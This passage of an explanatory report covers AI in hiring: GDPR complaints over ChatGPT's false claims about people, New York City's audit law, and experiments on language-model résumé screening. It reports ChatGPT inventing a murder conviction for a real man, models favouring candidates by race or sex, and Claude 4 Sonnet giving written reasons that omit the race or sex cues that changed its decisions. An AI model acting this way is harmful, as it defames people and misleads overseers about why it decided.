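That month, noyb filed a more serious complaint in Norway. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Someone who knew him slightly could have checked those details and believed the rest. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the answer and adjust the model.

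OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, from before it could search the web. noyb accepted that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer, but argued that the false information might still be in the model. noyb had directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish subsidiary did not make the relevant decisions. If the Norwegian authority reasons as the court in Rome did, this complaint will also go to Ireland. Neither complaint had led to a final decision by March 2026, if the Cross-Border Data Forum's count is right.

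Errors like these could easily affect hiring. A recruiter who looks up an applicant in a chat model and gets a false answer like the one about Holmen will probably reject the application, and may never tell the applicant why.

### Why a model is hard to correct

The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. It also gives individuals a right to correction and, in many situations, to erasure. These duties are straightforward for a credit bureau with a wrong date of birth on file. It changes one field in the person's record, and every later report has the right date.

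When a language model is trained on a passage that mentions someone, the passage slightly changes a very large number of parameters, each of which also helps the model write about unrelated subjects. No particular part of the trained model holds that person's date of birth, so the developer has no entry to look up and overwrite.

The model may also produce errors that were not in its training data. When asked for a person's date of birth, it generates a likely continuation. If the training text often gave the date, the answer will probably be right. If the text rarely or never gave it, the model may still supply a date, because a date usually follows the words "was born on". The developer can't remove such an error by deleting it from the training data, because the data never contained it.

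Adding a correct statement to the next round of training makes the right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Researchers have developed ways to edit a single fact inside a model, but an edit may fail when the user words the question differently, and it can alter related facts. The surest way to erase someone's data is to retrain the model without that data. Retraining for each request is very expensive, and the new model could still invent something about that person.

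It is also hard to check whether a correction has worked. Suppose a model makes a false accusation in 1% of its answers to a question. Someone who asks the question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the accusation. They would need to ask about 300 times to reduce that chance to 5%, and would still have tested only one wording of the question.

Authorities have disagreed about whether the model itself contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued that it does not, because it stores fragments of words and the relations between them. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a model's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The EDPB took a different position that December in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested, and said that authorities must assess each model individually. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data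 is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

The EDPB's position gives regulators more power over developers, because the GDPR continues to apply after training to any model that is not anonymous. In serious cases, a regulator can order the developer to delete the model. Under the opinion, a company that adopts another company's model should also check appropriately whether the developer trained it lawfully, for example by looking for a regulator's finding against it. Since the judgment in Rome, an employer checking ChatGPT would no longer find the Italian decision in force.

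### What companies do instead

Companies can filter a model's output without changing the model. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer before writing certain names. The best known was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Other names belonged to people who had complained of false statements, and one belonged to a member of the Garante's board. Such a filter works quickly, but it also blocks true statements and affects everyone with the same name. If the recruiter pasted in the résumé of an applicant with a blocked name, the model might fail to assess it.

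OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In April 2023, the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT. In its May 2024 report, the task force considered such warnings useful but not enough to comply with the duty of accuracy, since users are likely to take answers about people as fact. It also said that companies could not excuse a breach by claiming that compliance was technically impossible. These views were preliminary, and no authority has yet tested them in a final decision on accuracy.

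Retraining may remove an error, but people who complain have to wait for a new version and then check it themselves. Web search is a better remedy because the model retrieves pages about the person and writes its answer from them, so an error often has a source that somebody can correct. Web search appears to have worked for Holmen. But a recruitment product built on the same model may not have search switched on, and there is little to find online about many private individuals.

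The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, recommend that developers collect data from reliable sources, record the date and validate the data before training. These steps should reduce errors that a model learns from its sources, but not errors that first appear in its output.

The right to correction works better against a deployer. Once the recruiter saves the model's comment on an applicant, it is an ordinary record that the employer can correct. But correcting the comment does not change the ranking, so the applicant also needs the employer to reconsider the application. American consumer reporting law has its own correction rights, which are at issue in *Kistler v. Eightfold*.

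### The provisions regulators used

| Case | GDPR duties at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italian block, March 2023 | Legal basis, information, accuracy, protection of children (Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25) | Lifted after four weeks |
| Italian fine, November 2024 | Legal basis, transparency, age checks, breach notification, compliance with an order (Articles 5, 6, 12, 13, 24, 25, 33 and 83) | Annulled in March 2026 |
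| noyb complaint in Austria, April 2024 | Accuracy and access (Articles 5, 12 and 15) | Passed to Ireland |
| noyb complaint in Norway, March 2025 | Accuracy (Article 5) | No final decision by March 2026 |

None of these cases involved Article 22. They concerned how OpenAI collected data and what ChatGPT generated about people, and nobody alleged that OpenAI had used the model to make decisions about them. Opinion 28/2024 expressly excludes automated decisions. The Irish Data Protection Commission now supervises OpenAI. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has about seven pages of observations on legal basis and about one on automated decisions.

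The ChatGPT cases therefore offer the recruiter's employer little guidance on Article 22. They would be more useful to an applicant who wanted to challenge a false statement in the model's answer.

### The Council's text on AI and legitimate interest

Developers often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, set three conditions for using it. The organisation must have a lawful and clearly stated interest. It must need the data, so it cannot use this basis if a less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the organisation's interest.

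The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included an article confirming that AI developers could rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis. The member states' April draft explicitly opposed this, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The idea returned in a draft of 21 May, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*.

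The position that the Council agreed on 21 October includes Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, this article would allow organisations to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Because it covers operating a model, it could apply to an employer that screens résumés with a chat model as well as to the company that trained the model. The article would give the employer a clearer legal basis for using the data, but would not exempt the employer from Article 22.

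The Council presents the change as a clarification that keeps safeguards in place. White reports that Thomas Byrne, European affairs minister of Ireland, which chaired the talks, said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". There is some support for calling it a clarification, because legitimate interest could already justify training under Opinion 28/2024. In May 2025, an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on its users' public posts on this basis.

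noyb calls the article a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who had never used an AI product and whose data were decades old. The teachers' unions behind ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) made a more cautious version of this argument about a September draft. They warned that naming AI in the law would create a presumption in its favour and tilt the balance against students and staff.

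The main disagreement is whether the article replaces the balancing of interests or only confirms that AI can be a legitimate interest. Cornelißen thinks it keeps the balancing test, because that test is part of the legal basis the article refers to. On this reading, noyb's word "automatically" is too strong. The unions' concern is harder to dismiss, since companies will argue that legislators would not have added an article that changed nothing.

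The safeguards are also weaker than they may appear. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, but the October text refers to the existing right, under which a company can continue processing if it shows compelling grounds. noyb points out that the existing right would apply anyway. That is correct for processing based on legitimate interest, though Cornelißen reports that the text extends the right to AI processing on any legal basis.

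For sensitive data, such as health data, the Council's text comes close to accepting the filters that companies already use. According to Cornelißen, the text allows such data in training material only if they are there incidentally, and a company that finds them must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The task force had refused to accept technical impossibility as an excuse, but this provision would let a company that cannot delete the data comply by other means.

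In September, Germany proposed going further and restricting people's rights to information, correction and erasure against AI companies, according to noyb's *KI* (2026). noyb also lists Germany as a supporter of the October text, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Both may be right, because the German objections Rudl describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not the article on AI. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

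## New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, unlike the GDPR, requires an employer to count how many men and women a language model selected if the model is an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). Employers decide for themselves whether a model qualifies, and few have published an audit.

### What the law requires

New York City defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that "issues simplified output". A tool qualifies only if the employer also uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening people for a job or promotion. The definition excludes tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters if they neither support such decisions nor materially affect anyone.

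The council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which followed two earlier drafts, defines both phrases. A simplified output is a prediction or classification, such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. The output of a tool that only translates or transcribes existing text does not count.

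A tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that treats a score as one of several equally weighted considerations is outside the law.

The independent auditor who does the yearly test cannot have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish the summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. Under DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, a vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but only the employer is responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

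At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city what the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to offer one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for each other violation that day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to notify a candidate. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that the law does not specify whether to count violations by system, by applicant or by job posting. If an employer screens 200 city residents in one day without notifying them, it could owe up to $100,000 for the missing notices if each applicant counts as a violation, or up to $500 if all of them count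 as one. The law's reference to notifying "a candidate" supports counting each applicant separately.

### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose the recruiter with the 200 résumés, 100 from men and 100 from women, now works in Manhattan and this time asks the chat model to name everyone worth a phone interview. It names 40 men and 28 women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold.

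The recruiter then adds a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore gaps between jobs. The model now names 38 men and 34 women, and the ratio rises to 0.89. If the recruiter had instead asked for people with steady full-time careers, the model might have named 45 men and 23 women, for a ratio of 0.51. These numbers are invented, but the ratios are calculated using the city's formula. Given the same applicants, the same model could produce a ratio above or below the threshold depending on one sentence in the prompt.

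The auditor must repeat the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex. This can reveal a gap that doesn't show up in the figures for men and women. In the list with the 0.89 ratio, the model might have chosen 22 of 50 white men (44%) and 5 of 20 Black women (25%). If white men had the highest selection rate of any group, the ratio for Black women would be 0.57. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than four people.

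For tools that give scores, the city has auditors replace the selection rate in the calculation with a scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

An employer that interviews only its highest scorers can have a perfect impact ratio under this formula and still interview very few women. Suppose the model scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews the top 40 scorers, and 34 are men and six are women, a ratio calculated from the interviews would be 0.18. The article *Local Law 144* (2023), which examines the city's formulas for scores, concludes that neither the median test nor an earlier version using average scores can reliably detect bias, because neither captures differences across the whole range of scores.

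The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool. DCWP confirms in its answers that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit. Its rule illustrates a properly completed audit with an invented employer that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 compared with Hispanic men.

Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and *Mobley v. Workday* concerns who is liable for a tool's discriminatory results. A published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for ignoring the audit law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that expects a bad result therefore has a financial reason not to commission the audit.

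### Whether a chat model is an AEDT

The recruiter's use of the chat model fits the definition fairly well. A list of people to interview is a recommendation, and a recruiter who invites everyone on it without reading the other applicants' files relies on the list alone. The law covers screening at any stage, so it doesn't matter that the interviews come later.

The employer could make a weak argument that the chat model falls outside the rule's definition of machine learning and artificial intelligence. That definition requires a computer to have at least partly identified the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters "in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification". The employer could argue that the developer's computers set the model's parameters to predict words, not to judge applicants. But the rule gives an assessment of a candidate's fit as an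 example of a prediction, and DCWP broadened this part of the definition in its final version.

The narrow meaning of "substantially assist" gives employers a much easier way to avoid an audit. It makes the law's application depend on how software is used, so the same chat model can be an automated employment decision tool when one recruiter uses it and not when another does. Wright and colleagues observe that two employers with identical models can have different legal obligations because they describe their internal procedures differently. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of an employer that has AI analyse a candidate's voice and body language, but does not need an audit if it considers a couple of other factors equally important.

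The comparison of weights can also make the law's coverage depend on how an employer divides up its other criteria. Suppose a model's score counts for 40% of a final mark and a work sample counts for 60%. The work sample weighs more, so the model is not an AEDT. If the employer splits the work sample into accuracy and style, at 30% each, the model's score becomes the heaviest criterion and the employer needs an audit, even though the score's effect on the final mark has not changed. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the Court of Justice asks how strongly a decision draws on a score, which would not depend on how the employer divides up the other criteria.

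Few recruiters who use a chat model give its answer a percentage weight. They read the answer, look at some résumés and form an impression. A recruiter who later says the answer was "just one input" may believe it, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would need the conversation and the interview list to show that it counted for more.

The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific position. DCWP does not require an audit when an employer uses a tool to search a bank of résumés or to invite people to apply. An agent built on a language model could search thousands of professional profiles and invite 50 people to apply, and the people it rejected would not be candidates under the rule. This exclusion matters more as employers use software to find applicants.

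A recruiter might instead ask for a short summary of each application. The rule does not mention such summaries. An employer could compare them to transcripts, which the rule excludes, but a summary leaves out most of the original words. The rule also counts assigning "a skill or trait to a candidate" as a tag. Reporting that an applicant led a team of six only restates the résumé, but calling the applicant a natural leader assigns a trait, and adding that the applicant would suit the job makes a prediction.

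Whether a summary is a simplified output may therefore depend on a few adjectives, which can change each time the recruiter runs the prompt. An auditor could count them. The rule requires separate calculations when a tool sorts people into groups such as leadership styles, so if the model describes 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women as leaders, the ratio for women is 0.60. Counting is harder for a chat model than for a scoring product with a fixed list of tags, because the chat model can also write "takes charge" or "likes to be in control". The auditor would have to decide which phrases mean the same thing and which are compliments. Even if the summaries count as simplified output, an employer whose recruiter also reads the full résumé can say that the summary was not the main criterion, so most uses of summaries will probably fall outside the law.

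An employer that accepts that its chat model is an AEDT will also have difficulty with the notice. An employer using a scorecard can copy the scorecard's list of qualifications onto its careers page. An employer using a chat model can list the qualifications named in the prompt, but it cannot promise that the model ignored everything else in the résumé. A recruiter who decides to use a chat model immediately, without planning ahead, will also have missed the deadline for giving notice, unless the employer posted a general notice in advance.

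### What an auditor would test

An auditor hired by an employer must first decide what counts as the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process around it or some part of that process. The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the system and what evidence to collect. With a chat model, the auditor could test the model alone or together with the recruiter's prompt.

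If the model alone counts as the AEDT, an audit can combine the results of very different prompts. The rule permits auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same AEDT, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. Suppose one employer's prompt selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another's selects 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.50. Together they selected 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.00. A third employer that has never used the model could rely on this audit, even though the audit covered neither its prompt nor its applicants.

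If the tool is the model together with its prompt, the audit more closely measures what happens to applicants, but it no longer applies once the recruiter rewrites a sentence of the prompt. An employer could solve this by auditing one approved prompt and forbidding staff to change it, though it would lose some of the flexibility that makes a chat model useful. It would also need to record the model's version and settings. The rule requires the employer to publish the date it began using the tool, but not a version number, so a reader could not tell whether the supplier had replaced the model since the audit.

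The rule normally requires the audit to use historical data from real applicants, including their sex, race and ethnicity. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chat model usually has none of this demographic information, and DCWP does not allow auditors to infer it from names or by other means. The employer would have to ask applicants for it and match their replies to the model's answers.

When there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead. This could be a better way to audit a language model. The auditor could write matched résumés that differ only in the name, run them through the approved prompt many times and compare the results, much as researchers do in the experiments on résumé screening. But DCWP has set no requirements for test data and leaves the auditor to judge what is statistically significant, so a poorly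 designed experiment could still comply.

### What employers have published

Wright and colleagues studied compliance in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search employers' websites as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed.

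The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice. The sample came largely from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

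The low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. If the researchers found no audit, the employer may have no AEDT, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have hidden the audit well. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer had anything to publish. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" over whether the law covers them.

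One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated employment decision tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had also moved away from such tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Neither source shows whether the people who took over the screening were fairer than the software.

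The audit results that employers published looked good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. The researchers could not tell whether the tools were fair or whether employers with bad results had not published their audits.

The results look less favourable in a larger collection. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study. Its 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ratios could have come from as many as nine reports. An audit that compares many small groups is also more likely to include a low ratio by chance.

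Missing data is a more serious problem. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, and that several lacked it for far more applicants than they included. In the recruiter's first list, the model selected 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.70. If the list also had 20 women who did not state their sex, and the model rejected them all, counting them would lower the selection rate for women to 28 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.58. If the model selected all 20, counting them would raise the ratio to 1.00.

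Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate the possible range for each published ratio, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Some of the audits that used test data measured nothing about hiring. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually show little difference between large groups, however the tool treats real applicants. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

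Comparing audits from year to year was also difficult. The researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a ratio had changed because of different applicants or a different tool.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

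In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city received only two complaints about AEDTs in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's number for complaints and information. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

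Two complaints are therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Even a working phone line would not help most applicants, because DCWP asks complainants for the tool's name and type. Applicants can learn these from an employer that notifies them properly, but an applicant rejected by a recruiter who used a chat model has no way to know that a tool was involved.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had published the results. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had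 compiled of employers with published audits, so the review could not find employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

How much DCWP could have done is partly in dispute. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller believed that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it.

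DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer reviews of published audits, and more interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who describe these refusals, work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The refusals, however, give employers little reason to expect it.

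The changes DCWP accepted will help mainly with vendors' products. An inspector who watches a demonstration of a scoring product can compare it with the published audit. A demonstration of a chat model would show only how it answered that day's prompt, so the inspector would need the recruiter's saved conversations. DCWP declined the recommendations most likely to lead it to an employer that had never published anything.

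Enforcement may still become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis, and advises companies to list any AEDTs they use. In a speech before an October city council hearing on AI, Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

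The council has so far not changed the law's definitions. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), passed in December 2025, requires a study of AEDTs and other algorithmic tools, limited to their effects on city employees and on hiring for city jobs. The city's technology department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the council set no deadline for finishing it. In May 2026, a council member introduced a bill to create an AI watchdog office, which would run an online complaint portal and refer cases to other agencies. DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no amendment, and the pending DCWP rules that WilmerHale describes concern hidden fees and AI chatbots.

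Connecticut has borrowed from New York City's law but dropped the audit. As Cunningham and Witt explain, from October 2027 employers there will have to notify applicants when the output of an automated tool is a substantial factor in an employment decision. The output can be a substantial factor without outweighing every other criterion, so employers should find this rule harder to avoid by rearranging the weights. The notice must include the tool's trade name and the categories of personal data it will analyse. An employer in Hartford that relied on a chat model's shortlist would have to tell applicants which model it used, but would not have to check how many women the model had left off.

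## What experiments on language models as résumé screeners have found

An audit like New York's counts the people a tool selected, but it cannot show whether a rejected applicant would have been selected under a different name. Researchers study that question with correspondence experiments, in which they submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of identity, usually the name, and compare the responses.

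The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in 2004 by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. A later experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

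A language model handles each request separately, so a researcher can submit the same résumé under two names and see whether the name changed the answer. An employer that received both versions would notice.

### Whom the models favour

The best-known early result resembles those of the experiments on employers. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises the study as finding that White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons and that Black men did worst. The 85% is how often White-associated names led, not by how much. Caliskan warned in a University of Washington (2024) press release that small companies might try to hire with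 generative AI. The study is only indirect evidence about chat models, because embedding models don't generate text.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested one of OpenAI's GPT models by having it score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. The model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, though the effects were only 1–2%. Averaging the scores of Black men and women together would partly hide the lower scores of Black men.

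Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and April 2026. They matched invented candidates to 6,006 real entry-level job postings and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen, allowing only "yes" or "no". Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a Black name and one with a White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved White names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. No later model significantly favoured White names or men. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are weak given how many models the researchers tested. Ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

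In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. They stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status instead of relying on names. Twenty of the models had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After adjusting for qualifications, those 20 chose women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

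These designs use a standard prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested prompts that look more like an employer's. Every prompt in the study told the model not to discriminate. With little other context, the gaps in approval rates by race and gender were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The largest gaps in the study reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black or female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

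Estimates of pay show the opposite pattern for women. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five mostly older models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Every model gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the descriptions also differed between versions, so a man might be a "technical lead" where a woman was a "people manager". The researchers repeated the test with four models on 300 résumés whose descriptions were identical across versions. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior HR expert.

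### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Signal of identity | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Name | Rank by similarity to the job description | White applicants, men |
| An and colleagues | Name | Score out of 100 | Women; Black men did worse |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no | White applicants and men in 2023; mostly Black applicants and women since |
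| Wang and colleagues | Stated trait | Choose one of two | Women, Black and non-disabled applicants |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Yes or no, with company details | Black applicants, women |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns, affiliations and wording | Estimate a salary | Men |

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant explains part of the change since 2023. Wang and colleagues compared ten assistants with the text predictors they were built from, and found that this training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large. Developers use this training partly to make models safer, and the researchers found that one open model's safety examples discussed the treatment of disabled people less often than that of women or racial groups.

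However, the same training made the models three to five times as responsive to qualifications, so relative to the effects of skills and education, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only slightly and the disability penalty shrank. Much of what the title calls amplification may be a general increase in how strongly the models respond to anything on a résumé.

The task given to the model determines whether a small preference is visible. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that most models shortlisted every candidate when asked for a yes or no, which left no gap to measure. When the models gave scores, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was under 0.13 points out of 100. A model that has to choose between two equal candidates can't give them the same mark, so a slight preference or the order of the résumés can decide the result.

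Models also differ in how they respond to names. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a fast version of Gemini rated one weak résumé lower with a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while a fast version of Claude rated a strong résumé higher with a name than without one.

The wording of the prompt also affects the models' choices. When a person rephrased Castleman's prompt without changing its meaning, a measure of how well the choices matched qualifications fell by 0.06 on average. Karvonen and Marks found that asking the models to write out their reasoning removed the racial gap that details about Meta had produced, but the gap returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

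Even studies of the same version of a model can conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two experiments on the same release of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation. If an employer used that release, the employer and a rejected applicant could each cite a published experiment to support their case.

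### How people respond to a biased recommendation

These gaps would matter less if recruiters corrected a model's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people do so, with 528 participants in the United States. Each had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two of the qualified candidates were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The researchers wrote the simulated AI recommendations themselves so that they could control the bias.

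Participants chose White and non-White candidates about equally often when they had no recommendation. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants followed them almost exactly. When the recommendations for well-paid jobs named only White or only non-White candidates, participants favoured the same group about 90% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor largely followed them.

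The participants were paid volunteers rather than professional recruiters, and all the main candidates had men's names. Recruiters who know the job and have more time might do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) supports this with data from a real recruitment platform, where human recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than those from automated matching alone, and more deliberation made the lists fairer still.

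These results are compatible if the order in which people see résumés and recommendations matters. Recruiters on the platform could search a database of CVs themselves, while the volunteers saw the recommendations alongside the résumés. For the recruiter with 200 applications, this strengthens the case for reading a sample of files before using the model. It also weakens an employer's claim that a person's approval of a list makes the decision human under Article 22. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason.

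Training the reviewers may help a little. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. But no comparison between individual groups was statistically significant, so the evidence is too weak for an employer to rely on such training.

### Fixes and how well they hold

The simplest fix is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions worked with a minimal prompt but failed once the prompt described a company.

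Removing names is also unreliable. *Beyond the Name* found that models could still infer candidates' ethnic background from the rest of the résumé, but it found no detectable effect on shortlisting. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a college alumni group, models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Wording may also reveal a candidate's sex, according to research cited in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*.

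Reading a model's written reasons may not reveal to an employer that its decisions are biased. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's written reasoning mentioned either.

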